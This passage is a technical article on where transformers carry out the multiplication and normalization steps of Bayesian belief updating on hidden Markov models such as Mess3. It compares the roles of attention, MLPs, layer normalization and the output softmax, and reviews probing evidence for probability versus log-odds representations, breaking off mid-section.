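# Where Transformers Perform the Normalization and Nonlinear Steps of Belief Updating

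## What a belief update requires and what a transformer can add up

Bayesian belief updating revises a set of probabilities when new evidence comes in. An observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies each one by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then divides the results by their total so that they sum to one. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, has no obvious way to do the multiplication or the division. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. Between input and output it keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream, and its layers change that vector only by adding to it.

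Small transformers nevertheless learn to predict almost exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained some on sequences for which the exact Bayesian predictions can be computed. The networks' predictions differed from the exact ones by about 0.0001 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. Sums alone cannot produce these predictions, so some nonlinear part of the network must do the remaining computation. A transformer has four kinds of nonlinear part, and researchers disagree about which of them does it.

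### Hidden states and beliefs about them

The usual test case is a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process whose state the observer never sees. At each step, the process emits one visible token and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) represents such a process with one matrix per token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $z$ and moves to state $j$.

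The observer can't know the state but can have a belief state: the probability distribution over hidden states, given the tokens seen so far. Write it as a row vector $\eta$. When token $z$ arrives, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up the entries. The numerator is the unnormalized belief. Its total, the denominator, is also the probability that the observer should have given to token $z$ just before it arrived. Dividing by that total is renormalization.

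According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the optimal prediction on such data comes from computing the posterior over hidden states, $\eta$, and then averaging the next-token probabilities over it. A transformer can do the averaging easily because it is linear, so the only difficulty is computing $\eta$.

Trained transformers do seem to contain the normalized belief. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on one HMM and fitted a linear probe, a linear map from activations to the quantity of interest, to the last residual stream. The probe recovered the belief with a mean squared error of 0.0004. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports the same kind of readout from Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf language model, after a prompt containing only HMM tokens. These results establish that something close to the normalized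 belief is present inside the network, but not how it got there. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for a circuit that performs the updates, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that they also did not test the probe's directions causally.

### The update on Mess3

Much of this work uses one family of HMMs, called Mess3, because both the belief and the correct prediction for any belief are exactly computable. Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, one token for each state; number both 0, 1 and 2. Two parameters set it. A state emits its own token with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two with probability $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$. The process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays where it is with probability $y = 1-2x$. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures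 in Transformer Representations*, give matrices in which every entry is a product: the probability of the move times the probability that the state moved into emits the token. At their setting $\alpha = 0.6$, $x = 0.15$, which makes $\beta = 0.2$ and $y = 0.7$, the matrix for token 0 is

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.42 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.14 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.03 & 0.14 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first column carries the factor $\alpha$, because state 0 favors token 0, and the other two columns carry $\beta$. The $\alpha$ moves to the second column in $T^{(1)}$ and to the third in $T^{(2)}$, and everything else follows the same pattern. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the same definition, so numbers calculated for Mess3 in one paper also apply in another if the parameters match.

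The matrix combines two steps. First, the belief spreads out because the hidden state may have moved. Each entry $\eta_i$ becomes $0.15 + 0.55\,\eta_i$, whichever token arrives. Then the token's evidence reweights the entries. Token 0 multiplies the three entries by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Agarwal and colleagues call the first step belief transport and the second belief accumulation. The update ends by dividing each entry by the total.

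The initial belief is uniform, $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. This is the long-run distribution of the hidden state, so spreading leaves it unchanged. If the first token is 0, weighting by the evidence gives $(0.2, 0.067, 0.067)$, and dividing by the total, $1/3$, gives $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. If the second token is also 0, spreading changes the belief to $(0.48, 0.26, 0.26)$, and weighting by the evidence gives $(0.288, 0.052, 0.052)$. Dividing by the total, 0.392, gives $(0.735, 0.133, 0.133)$.

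The same arithmetic applies to the other short sequences. The unnormalized beliefs in this table come from starting with the uniform belief and multiplying through each sequence without dividing at any step.

| Tokens, in order | Unnormalized belief | Total | Belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.200, 0.067, 0.067) | 0.333 | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| 0, 0 | (0.096, 0.017, 0.017) | 0.131 | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) |
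| 0, 1 | (0.032, 0.052, 0.017) | 0.101 | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |
| 1, 0 | (0.052, 0.032, 0.017) | 0.101 | (0.513, 0.316, 0.171) |
| 1, 1 | (0.017, 0.096, 0.017) | 0.131 | (0.133, 0.735, 0.133) |

Order matters, since the state may have moved since the older token, and so the newer token counts for more.

For Mess3 at this setting, the probability that the next token is $i$ is $0.26 + 0.22\,\eta_i$. The belief and the next-token prediction therefore contain the same information on different scales, so a probe that finds the belief in a Mess3 network may have found only the prediction. This fits a result in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, where beliefs could be decoded better from activations than from the true next-token probabilities for every HMM in the comparison except Mess3.

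### Why no sum of per-token terms can do it

Suppose a network computes its estimate of the belief by adding up one term per token. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, its estimate of the first entry of the belief has the form

$$F(a, b) = c + f(a) + g(b)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $f$ and $g$ are any functions at all. They can differ from each other, so the network may weight the newer token more heavily. Now add up the estimates for 00 and 11:

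$$F(0,0) + F(1,1) = 2c + f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1)$$

The estimates for 01 and 10 have the same sum as the estimates for 00 and 11, because both sums contain the same four terms. So any additive estimate must satisfy $F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0)$.

For the true beliefs, the first entries after 00 and 11 are $36/49$ and $13/98$, which sum to 0.867. The first entries after 01 and 10 are $6/19$ and $39/76$, which sum to 0.829. Because these sums differ, no choice of $c$, $f$ and $g$ can match all four entries. The sums also differ at $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, the values that Shai and colleagues used, where they are 0.987 and 0.948.

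Changing the second token from 0 to 1 lowers the first entry by 0.419 if the first token was 0, and by 0.381 if it was 1. An additive rule has to give the second token the same effect in both cases, but under Bayes' rule a token's effect depends on the belief before the update.

The gap is small, though. The best additive rule, fitted by unweighted least squares to the first entry for all nine two-token sequences, has a largest error of about 0.026. A network that only added would therefore look roughly right on these short sequences, and someone using a loose measure of accuracy could mistake it for Bayesian. Piotrowski and colleagues find that the attention layer of a one-layer transformer does learn a sum of this kind, which they call the constrained belief update.

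### The product and the division are separate problems

A single failed test does not distinguish between two missing operations: multiplying the current belief by the evidence from the new token, and dividing by the total.

The division can wait. Dividing a vector by a number and then multiplying it by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying first and dividing afterwards. An observer can therefore carry the unnormalized belief through the whole sequence and divide once at the end. For tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and starting belief $\pi$,

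$$\eta = \frac{\pi\, T^{(z_1)} T^{(z_2)} \cdots T^{(z_n)}}{\pi\, T^{(z_1)} T^{(z_2)} \cdots T^{(z_n)}\mathbf{1}}$$

which is how Shai and colleagues write the belief after a full sequence. The table has an instance of it: $(0.096, 0.017, 0.017)$ divided by its total of 0.131 gives $(0.735, 0.133, 0.133)$, the same belief as the two-stage calculation.

If the division is postponed, the vector shrinks with each token. Its entries sum to the probability of the entire sequence, and at this setting each further token reduces that sum by a factor of somewhere between two and four. After ten tokens, the length of the longest sequences that Piotrowski and colleagues analyzed, the sum is below one two-thousandth. A network that postponed the division would have to keep the vector's proportions accurate as it shrank, in a residual stream that also holds quantities of ordinary size.

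The network can't postpone the multiplication, at least while it represents beliefs as plain probabilities. (Logarithms turn products into sums, which changes the problem.) The unnormalized beliefs in the table already fail the additivity test. Their first entries after 00 and 11 sum to 0.113, and those after 01 and 10 sum to 0.084. The first sum is 35 percent larger than the second, compared with 5 percent for the normalized beliefs. Repeated tokens are more probable than mixed ones in Mess3, so their unnormalized beliefs are larger overall, and normalization removes that difference. The normalized belief is thus closer to a sum of per-token terms than the unnormalized one is. This favors a network that starts from an additive estimate and corrects it over one that computes the raw products and divides later, although it doesn't show which of the two gradient descent finds.

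A linear map also cannot perform the division. Doubling $(0.288, 0.052, 0.052)$ leaves the renormalized result unchanged, whereas it would double the output of a linear map. So if a component could only multiply beliefs by evidence, or only divide, the other step would have to happen elsewhere.

### One transformer block, in the order of computation

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Every component adds its output to the residual stream. The logits, the scores from which the network makes its final prediction, are a linear function of that sum. Any nonlinear step must therefore happen inside a component, before its output is added, or after the last block.

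In current models each block starts with layer normalization. For the vector $v$ at one position, this subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned gain and bias:

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu(v)}{\sigma(v)} + \delta$$

Ferrando and colleagues note that layer normalization would be a linear map plus a constant if $\sigma(v)$ never changed. It is nonlinear because it divides by a number that depends on the vector itself. Some models, including Llama 2, skip subtracting the mean and divide by the root mean square, which also depends on the input.

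Attention comes next, and it is the only component that moves information between positions. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position $i$ with a key vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$, which yields a score $s_{ij}$. The attention softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted sum:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

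Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix.

If the weights $a_{ij}$ are fixed, so that they depend on the positions but not on the tokens, the output is linear in the vectors that the head moves. If each $x_j$ also encodes only one token, the output is a sum with one term per token, which is the form $c + f(a) + g(b)$ that fails the additivity test. More layers of the same kind don't help, because a linear map of a linear map is still linear. This case is close to what happens in practice, since Piotrowski and colleagues found that on Mess3 the learned weights hardly depend on the tokens and decay with distance. The argument fails only when the weights depend on content. Each contribution is then the product of a weight that depends on several tokens and a vector that depends on one, and an additive network can't form such products.

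After a second layer normalization, the MLP layer acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear activation $g$ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(v) = g(v W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Common choices for $g$ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU, a smooth variant. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses GELU in a network with this same order of operations. The function $g$ keeps the two matrices from collapsing into one linear map and lets the layer detect combinations of tokens. For example, suppose attention delivers two numbers to the current position. The first is 1 if the first token was 0, the second is 1 if the second token was 0, and each is 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit that adds them and subtracts 1 outputs 1 after the sequence 00 and 0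 after any other. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, prove more generally that one ReLU layer can mark every possible combination of the last few tokens, and that the optimal prediction is linear in those marks. This construction needs one unit per combination, which means nine units for two tokens of Mess3 but 59,049 for ten. The proof shows that an MLP *can* supply the missing step on short sequences, but a network with a few hundred hidden units probably uses a different method on longer ones.

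After the last block, and in many models after one more layer normalization, a learned matrix maps the residual stream to one logit $\ell_k$ per token. The output softmax then computes

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

The output softmax could perform a postponed division without extra computation. If each logit is the logarithm of an unnormalized next-token probability, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the denominator supplies the total needed to normalize. Earlier parts of the network would still have to compute the logarithms correctly.

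### Four accounts of the missing step

The two softmaxes and layer normalization all divide, but layer normalization divides by a standard deviation rather than a total. The MLP has no division and would have to approximate it. The product and the division are separate steps, so different components could perform them. The four accounts in the literature therefore conflict only if each is meant to explain both steps.

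1. On the MLP account, attention adds up one correction per past token and the MLP bends that sum into the true belief, as Piotrowski and colleagues propose for one-layer networks on Mess3 and as *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) has it in a construction where the feed-forward layer both multiplies and normalizes.
2. On the attention account, the softmax over past positions performs the Bayesian step itself, with weights that respond to the tokens and sum to one, a view that draws support from Agarwal and colleagues, whose transformers matched exact posteriors where MLPs of equal capacity failed.
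3. On the layer-normalization account, which Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, support, attention roughly averages the tokens and the division in the final layer normalization restores most of the strength of evidence that the averaging lost.
4. On the output-softmax account, nothing inside the network renormalizes: attention gathers the recent tokens, a linear map turns them into logits, and the only exponential and division that matter come at the very end, which is how Dai and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer that they trained on a single three-state HMM.

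## Probabilities or log-probabilities: how the choice moves the nonlinear step

The four accounts involve different components, but what any component has to compute depends on how the network stores its beliefs. A transformer could store either the probability of each hidden state or the logarithm of that probability. Both forms carry the same information, but they differ in which parts of a Bayesian update reduce to addition, which the residual stream already performs, and which parts need a nonlinear operation.

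### The update in three coordinate systems

Write $M_{ij}$ for the probability that the process moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and $e_j(z)$ for the probability that state $j$ emits token $z$, so that $T^{(z)}_{ij} = M_{ij}\,e_j(z)$. In normalized probabilities, the update is

$$\eta'_j = \frac{e_j(z)\sum_i \eta_i M_{ij}}{\sum_k e_k(z)\sum_i \eta_i M_{ik}}$$

The sum over $i$ in the numerator is the spreading step, which is linear. The factor $e_j(z)$ is the evidence. Because the belief and the token both vary, the network has to multiply two variable quantities before it divides.

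The unnormalized belief $u$ leaves out the denominator:

$$u'_j = e_j(z)\sum_i u_i M_{ij}$$

Spreading and evidence work as before, and only the division moves, to the end of the sequence.

Now take logarithms. With $\lambda_j = \log u_j$, the same update becomes

$$\lambda'_j = \log e_j(z) + \log \sum_i M_{ij}\, e^{\lambda_i}$$

With log-probabilities, the network adds evidence instead of multiplying it. A token's embedding, the vector with which it enters the residual stream, can hold $\log e_j(z)$, and attention can carry these values to later positions. Division also becomes easy, because dividing every probability by the same total subtracts the same number from every logarithm. That number cancels in the log-odds $\lambda_j - \lambda_k$, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, so a network that works in log-odds never has to renormalize. Spreading becomes hard, because the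 network has to exponentiate the logarithms, take a weighted sum and then take the logarithm again.

| Form of the belief | Spreading | Evidence from a new token | Renormalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized probabilities | linear | product | division at every step |
| Unnormalized beliefs | linear | product | one division at the end |
| Log-probabilities | logarithm of a sum of exponentials | addition | subtraction of a shared number, which cancels in log-odds |

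The evidence step is a kind of addition in a geometry that John Aitchison introduced in 1982 for data in which only ratios carry information, such as the proportions of chemicals in a mixture. As *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) describes it, adding two points means multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to sum to one. Adding the same third point to both leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the beliefs of two observers who see the same evidence about a fixed state stay the same distance apart. Spreading is not an addition in this geometry and can change that distance. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) uses the geometry to extend the additive form of Bayes' rule from two hypotheses to any number.

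### Mess3 in log-odds

In the worked example, observing token 0 triples the odds of state 0 against either other state, which adds $\ln 3 = 1.099$ to the log-odds.

If the first token is 0, the log-odds between states 0 and 2 are 1.099, and spreading then shrinks them to 0.613. If the first token is 1, they are zero and stay zero. The second token adds 1.099, 0 or −1.099, regardless of the first. The log-odds after two tokens therefore have exactly the form $f(a) + g(b)$, which did not fit the probabilities. For example, the values for 00 and 11 (1.712 and 0) have the same sum as those for 01 and 10 (0.613 and 1.099). Spreading has acted once by this point, but only on a belief that depended on the first token. Its effect is therefore a function of that token alone, and an embedding can store any function of a single token.

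The next spreading step acts on a belief that depends on both tokens, and after it the log-odds can no longer be written as a sum of per-token terms. The log-odds of states 0 and 2 for 00 and 11 sum to 0.910, but those for 01 and 10 sum to 0.854. If each token contributed a separate term, the two totals would be equal.

The best additive rule for these log-odds still comes close, with a largest error of 0.019 when fitted to all nine two-token sequences. A third token's evidence would add exactly, and the resulting error in any state's probability would be less than 0.005. The best additive rule for the probability itself was off by up to 0.026 after only two tokens. So a network that summed evidence in log form and converted the sum to probabilities with a softmax would track short Mess3 sequences better than one that summed corrections to the probabilities.

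On longer sequences, a plain running sum becomes very inaccurate. It adds 1.099 for each further 0 in an unbroken run, but spreading repeatedly shrinks the contribution of older evidence. The true log-odds approach $\ln 9 = 2.197$, equal to two tokens of evidence, and the belief in state 0 never exceeds $9/11$. Attention can partly reproduce this shrinkage. Near the uniform belief, spreading multiplies log-odds by 0.55, so attention weights that fall by about half with each step back would give roughly the right answer. The remaining error occurs at strong beliefs, where the amount of shrinkage depends on how strong the belief already is.

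### A hidden cause that never moves

If the hidden state stays the same for the whole sequence, $M$ is the identity matrix and the sum inside the logarithm has a single term. The logarithm then undoes the exponential, and the update becomes $\lambda'_j = \lambda_j + \log e_j(z)$. Over a whole sequence, as Chedid (2026) writes in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, the log-posterior of a hypothesis is its log-prior plus the sum of the log-likelihoods of all the tokens, minus a normalizing term. A model can maintain this belief by addition alone, however long the sequence gets.

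Prediction is another matter. The optimal next-token probability averages over the hypotheses, and the weights in that average are posterior probabilities, not their logarithms:

$$\log p(z) = \log \sum_j e^{\lambda_j} e_j(z) \;-\; \log \sum_j e^{\lambda_j}$$

This is another logarithm of a sum of exponentials, postponed from the update to the readout. The output softmax generally can't compute it, because it exponentiates one score per token, while the first sum here runs over hypotheses. Some earlier component has to do the exponentiating, unless each hypothesis corresponds to one answer token. In that case, the scores are the log-posteriors themselves, and the output softmax finishes the calculation.

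The averaging also causes errors on Mess3, and sooner than spreading does. After two tokens, the log-odds of the states are exactly additive, but the log-odds of the next tokens are not. The log-odds of next token 0 against next token 2 sum to 0.377 over the contexts 00 and 11 and to 0.327 over 01 and 10, whereas additivity would make the two sums equal. A network with additive attention, a linear map to the logits and an output softmax would therefore already be slightly wrong at the second token, even if it represented the log-odds of the states perfectly.

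If the network starts from probabilities instead, the averaging is linear, but the network has to convert the averaged probabilities to logarithms before the output softmax. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) prove that a transformer can turn posterior-weighted hidden states into the right predictions, using a ReLU MLP to approximate the logarithm. If trained networks do the same, at least one of their MLP layers has a job other than multiplying or renormalizing beliefs, and removing it would damage the predictions even if the belief was already correct.

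### Evidence for probabilities

Most of the evidence for probability coordinates goes back to Shai and colleagues. Their network has four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 dimensions and ReLU MLPs of 256 units, and it reads at most ten tokens. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent on freshly generated Mess3 sequences with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$. At this setting, tokens carry more information about the state and the state changes less often than in the worked example. They ran every possible input through the network, recorded the residual stream at every position, and computed the exact belief for each input. They then used least squares to fit an affine map $b \approx Wa + c$ from the activation $a$ to the belief $b$. The exact beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and the mapped activations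 reproduced this fractal in detail.

They checked that the fractal was not an artifact of the regression. A map fitted to a random fifth of the data did about as well on the remaining four fifths. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every activation to the center of the triangle. The regression error also fell gradually over training, along with the network's prediction loss.

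A probe on Mess3 can't distinguish the belief from the next-token prediction, so Shai and colleagues also tested a second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs decoded from the activations matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept distinctions between beliefs that affect only the prediction of later tokens.

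But the RRXOR regression worked only on the concatenated activations of all layers, so no single layer held the full belief in linear form. An attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream at its own depth, so no component of that network could have read off the complete vector of probabilities and updated it. Shai and colleagues also cite a network with hand-written weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief linearly. Evidently, optimal prediction doesn't require probability coordinates, and trained networks have them because of how they were trained.

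Yan and colleagues found probabilities in a setting where log-probabilities look easier to use, because the hidden cause never changes. They trained six-layer transformers on sequences that each came from one of three hidden tasks, such as three loaded dice or three Markov chains (processes in which the next token depends only on the current one). For each task, they averaged the network's hidden states after long contexts and subtracted the average over all tasks to get what they call a task vector. They then wrote the hidden state after each shorter context as a mixture of the three task vectors, with weights that sum to one.

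The weights tracked the exact posterior probabilities closely. In a middle layer of the Markov-chain network, a linear map from the weights explained 98 percent of the variance in the posterior on held-out positions, compared with 16 percent for random vectors of the same length. The weights also matched the posterior when Yan and colleagues allowed them to go below zero or above one. A running sum of log-likelihoods would have behaved differently, because with a fixed cause the log-odds keep growing as evidence accumulates, whereas probabilities level off. The match before the weights level off is better evidence than the leveling-off itself, since an average of log-likelihoods would level off too and the task vectors fix the endpoint by construction. The weights also affect the output, since setting them to arbitrary values moved the predictions toward the corresponding mixture.

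The mixture describes the middle of the network much better than the end. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, the mixture's $R^2$ was 0.60 and 0.52. By the final layer, the output logits explained 86 percent of the variance not explained by the task and the current token. This is roughly what one would expect if the network holds probabilities in its middle layers and converts them to logarithms before the output softmax.

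### Evidence for logarithms

The theoretical argument for logarithms starts from the model's output. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) sets the softmax formula for a language model's next-token probabilities equal to the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, then takes the logarithm of both sides. This connects the model's internal representation of a text to the posterior over the hidden concepts behind it. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) claims that the representations linearly encode the logarithms of those posteriors, at least approximately. This result requires, among other conditions, that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts and that the posterior given a token varies smoothly from one token to another. Mess3 violates the first condition because, at the setting of the worked example, the observer never becomes more than 82 percent sure of the state. The theorem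 therefore doesn't predict how a network should store such a belief.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found log-odds that add up in the behavior of a full-size language model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say a given statement. Before the question they placed up to 128 examples with answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissistic one. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. A short formula predicts how the log-odds of a persona-consistent answer respond:

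$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-c}$$

Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. The constant $b$ represents the prior, steering shifts it, and the examples supply evidence. Evidence grows more slowly than $N$, although it would grow in proportion to $N$ under the likelihood that Bigelow and colleagues started from. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities.

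The fit is impressive but is weak evidence about whether the network represents belief internally as probabilities or log-probabilities. The output softmax produces the answer probabilities, so the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are the difference between two logits. Any intervention that shifts that difference by a constant amount will look like added evidence, however the earlier layers store the belief. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages of the model's behavior, considered only two-way concepts, and found that the relation stopped being linear under strong steering.

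Yan and colleagues applied their task-vector method to the same model, using persona statements from the same data, and described the update in probabilities. In layer 6, the weight on the persona in the prompt rose from one third to 0.95 as the number of statements went from 0 to 128, while the weights on two other personas fell to near zero. They had no exact posterior for comparison and call the result qualitative. Both descriptions may be correct, since log-odds at the output can grow with evidence while a probability in an earlier layer saturates.

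Sometimes the choice of probe determines in advance whether beliefs are read as probabilities or log-probabilities. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fits a probe that applies a softmax to linear functions of the activations. Because a softmax exponentiates its inputs, this probe works well when the log-odds are linear in the activations. The regression that Shai and colleagues used works well when the probabilities themselves are linear in the activations. Success with either probe doesn't show that the other would have failed.

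### What a good linear fit cannot show

A probe can succeed because the input already contains the information the probe is trained to recover. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. He trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens, at three levels of difficulty. The transitions between states were the same at each level, but the tokens were less informative about the state at the harder levels. He stopped training each network once it came within 0.02 nats per token of the exact Bayesian prediction, which all 15 did. A ridge regression (a linear fit that penalizes large coefficients) then recovered the exact belief from the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.925 at the easy level, 0.849 at the medium and 0.777 at the hard.

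Those results are good by the usual standard. X then ran the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture, and on the last four tokens alone. The table shows the KL divergence between the true and decoded beliefs, where lower is better.

| Level | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
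| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and the raw tokens did better than the trained activations at every level. This is probably because an untrained transformer still passes token identities along and mixes them across positions, so a linear probe can choose its own weights for them. When each token carries only weak evidence, the belief is close to a sum of per-token terms, which the probe can compute itself.

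The hard level is a more extreme case than X suggests. With his emission probabilities, an observer who knew the hidden state exactly would predict the next token only about 0.019 nats better than one who always predicted the tokens' long-run frequencies. A network could therefore meet the 0.02-nat stopping rule without using its context, yet the probe still reached an $R^2$ of 0.777. For the same reason, the hard-level results are limited evidence about transformers that have learned the task. Even at the other levels, the networks trained on only 1,200 sequences for at most 30 passes. Shai and colleagues trained for far longer and saw the probe's error fall, so the belief representation in their Mess3 network was not just a by-product of the architecture.

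X also ran tests that a passive readout would fail. He sorted the activations into four clusters and measured how well the movements between clusters matched the true transitions between hidden states. The trained network clearly outperformed the untrained one only at the medium level, with a divergence of 0.221 compared with 0.271. He then replaced the activation at one position with one from another sequence. A replacement from a different cluster changed the prediction more than one from the same cluster did, by 0.227 nats at the easy level, 0.072 at the medium level and 0.002 at the hard level. So at the easy and medium levels, the clusters capture something that the rest of the network uses. But they can't show whether the coordinates are probabilities or log-odds, because beliefs that are close together in one are mostly close together in the other.

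A linear probe that recovers a learned belief may not show whether the network uses probabilities or log-probabilities. With two hypotheses and beliefs spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, a straight line from log-odds to probability explains more than 99.8 percent of the variance. If the beliefs run from 0.01 to 0.99, it still explains about 95 percent. In the worked example's Mess3, every belief lies between $1/11$ and $9/11$, so a linear fit there is very weak evidence of which form the network uses.

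The setting Shai and colleagues chose is more informative because beliefs there reach 0.989. In the two-hypothesis calculation with beliefs between 0.01 and 0.99, a straight-line fit from log-odds to probabilities has a mean squared error of 0.0037, about nine times the error they measured. The comparison is rough, since Mess3 has three states and its beliefs aren't evenly spread, but it is evidence that the network doesn't hold only log-odds. The network could still hold log-odds along with a few nonlinear functions of them, which a probe with 64 inputs could combine into a good approximation of the probabilities.

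Neither Shai and colleagues nor X fitted log-odds to the activations for comparison. Runs of a repeated token would be a good way to compare the two. In Shai and colleagues' setting, the belief in state 0 after one, two and three 0 tokens is 0.850, 0.975 and 0.988, while its log-odds against either other state are 2.43, 4.34 and 5.10. The third token should therefore move the activation along the belief direction about a tenth as far as the second did if the network stores probabilities, and about two fifths as far if it stores log-odds.

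## A one-layer transformer on Mess3: attention adds, the MLP corrects

In a one-layer transformer, recording the residual stream between attention and the MLP shows how much of the belief update attention has completed. Piotrowski and colleagues did this for networks trained on Mess3. They found a sum of separate corrections, one per past token, after attention, and the geometry of the exact beliefs after the MLP. This is the main evidence that the MLP completes the update. It shows that the missing step happens somewhere after attention, but doesn't fully establish that the MLP performs it.

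Shai and colleagues could not have seen the intermediate stage. They took their recordings after the MLP layers, according to a progress report by Simplex (2025), the research organization where Riechers and Shai work.

### The networks and the two fractals

The networks have a residual stream of 64 dimensions, an MLP with 256 hidden units, and one or two attention heads. Each position has a learned embedding, and there is no start-of-sequence token. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of $\alpha$ and $x$ on about 15 million tokens. They then ran all 88,572 possible sequences of up to ten tokens through each network.

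To look at the activations they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Unlike a linear probe, PCA has no access to the true beliefs, so it can't choose its weights to match them. (The researchers did rotate the PCA axes slightly in some cases, to line them up with the theory.)

At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the activations formed a fractal both after attention and after the MLP. The fractal after attention clearly differed from the fractal of exact beliefs, but the one after the MLP closely resembled it.

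### One correction per past token

To explain the fractal after attention, Piotrowski and colleagues asked what an observer could conclude by considering each past token in isolation. Before any tokens arrive, the belief is the long-run distribution $\pi$. A token $z_s$ at position $s$, taken alone, changes the belief about the current state from $\pi$ to $\Pr(S_d \mid z_s)$, where $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$. The observer adds up all of these changes:

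$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

This is the additive update. Each term depends on one token and on how long ago it appeared, so an attention head with fixed weights can compute the sum.

The terms are simple for Mess3. A single token 0 changes the uniform belief to $(\alpha, \beta, \beta)$, which at $\alpha = 0.6$ is a correction of $(0.267, -0.133, -0.133)$. Each later spreading step turns $\eta_i$ into $x + (1-3x)\,\eta_i$, so it multiplies every departure from $1/3$ by $\zeta = 1 - 3x$, or 0.55 in the worked example. Therefore

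$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \zeta^{\,d-s}\, c(z_s), \qquad c(0) = \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and $c(1)$ and $c(2)$ are the same vector with the 1 in the second or third place. Put as a step-by-step rule, the old estimate's departure from uniform shrinks to 55 percent, and the new token adds its correction, whatever the observer already believed.

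The factor $\zeta$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, which means that the matrix scales vectors in some direction by $\zeta$. The same decomposition works for other HMMs if their transition matrix is diagonalizable. Each eigenvalue other than 1 has its own sum over past tokens, with its own rate of decay. Mess3 needs only one rate of decay because both directions in the belief triangle share the same eigenvalue.

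### What the sum predicts about the weights

The residual stream after attention contains the current token's embedding $e_d$ plus the head's weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_s A_{d,s} v_s$. Here $A_{d,s}$ is the attention weight from position $d$ to position $s$. Piotrowski and colleagues assumed that some linear map takes this stream to the additive estimate. Viewed through that map, the terms have to match one by one:

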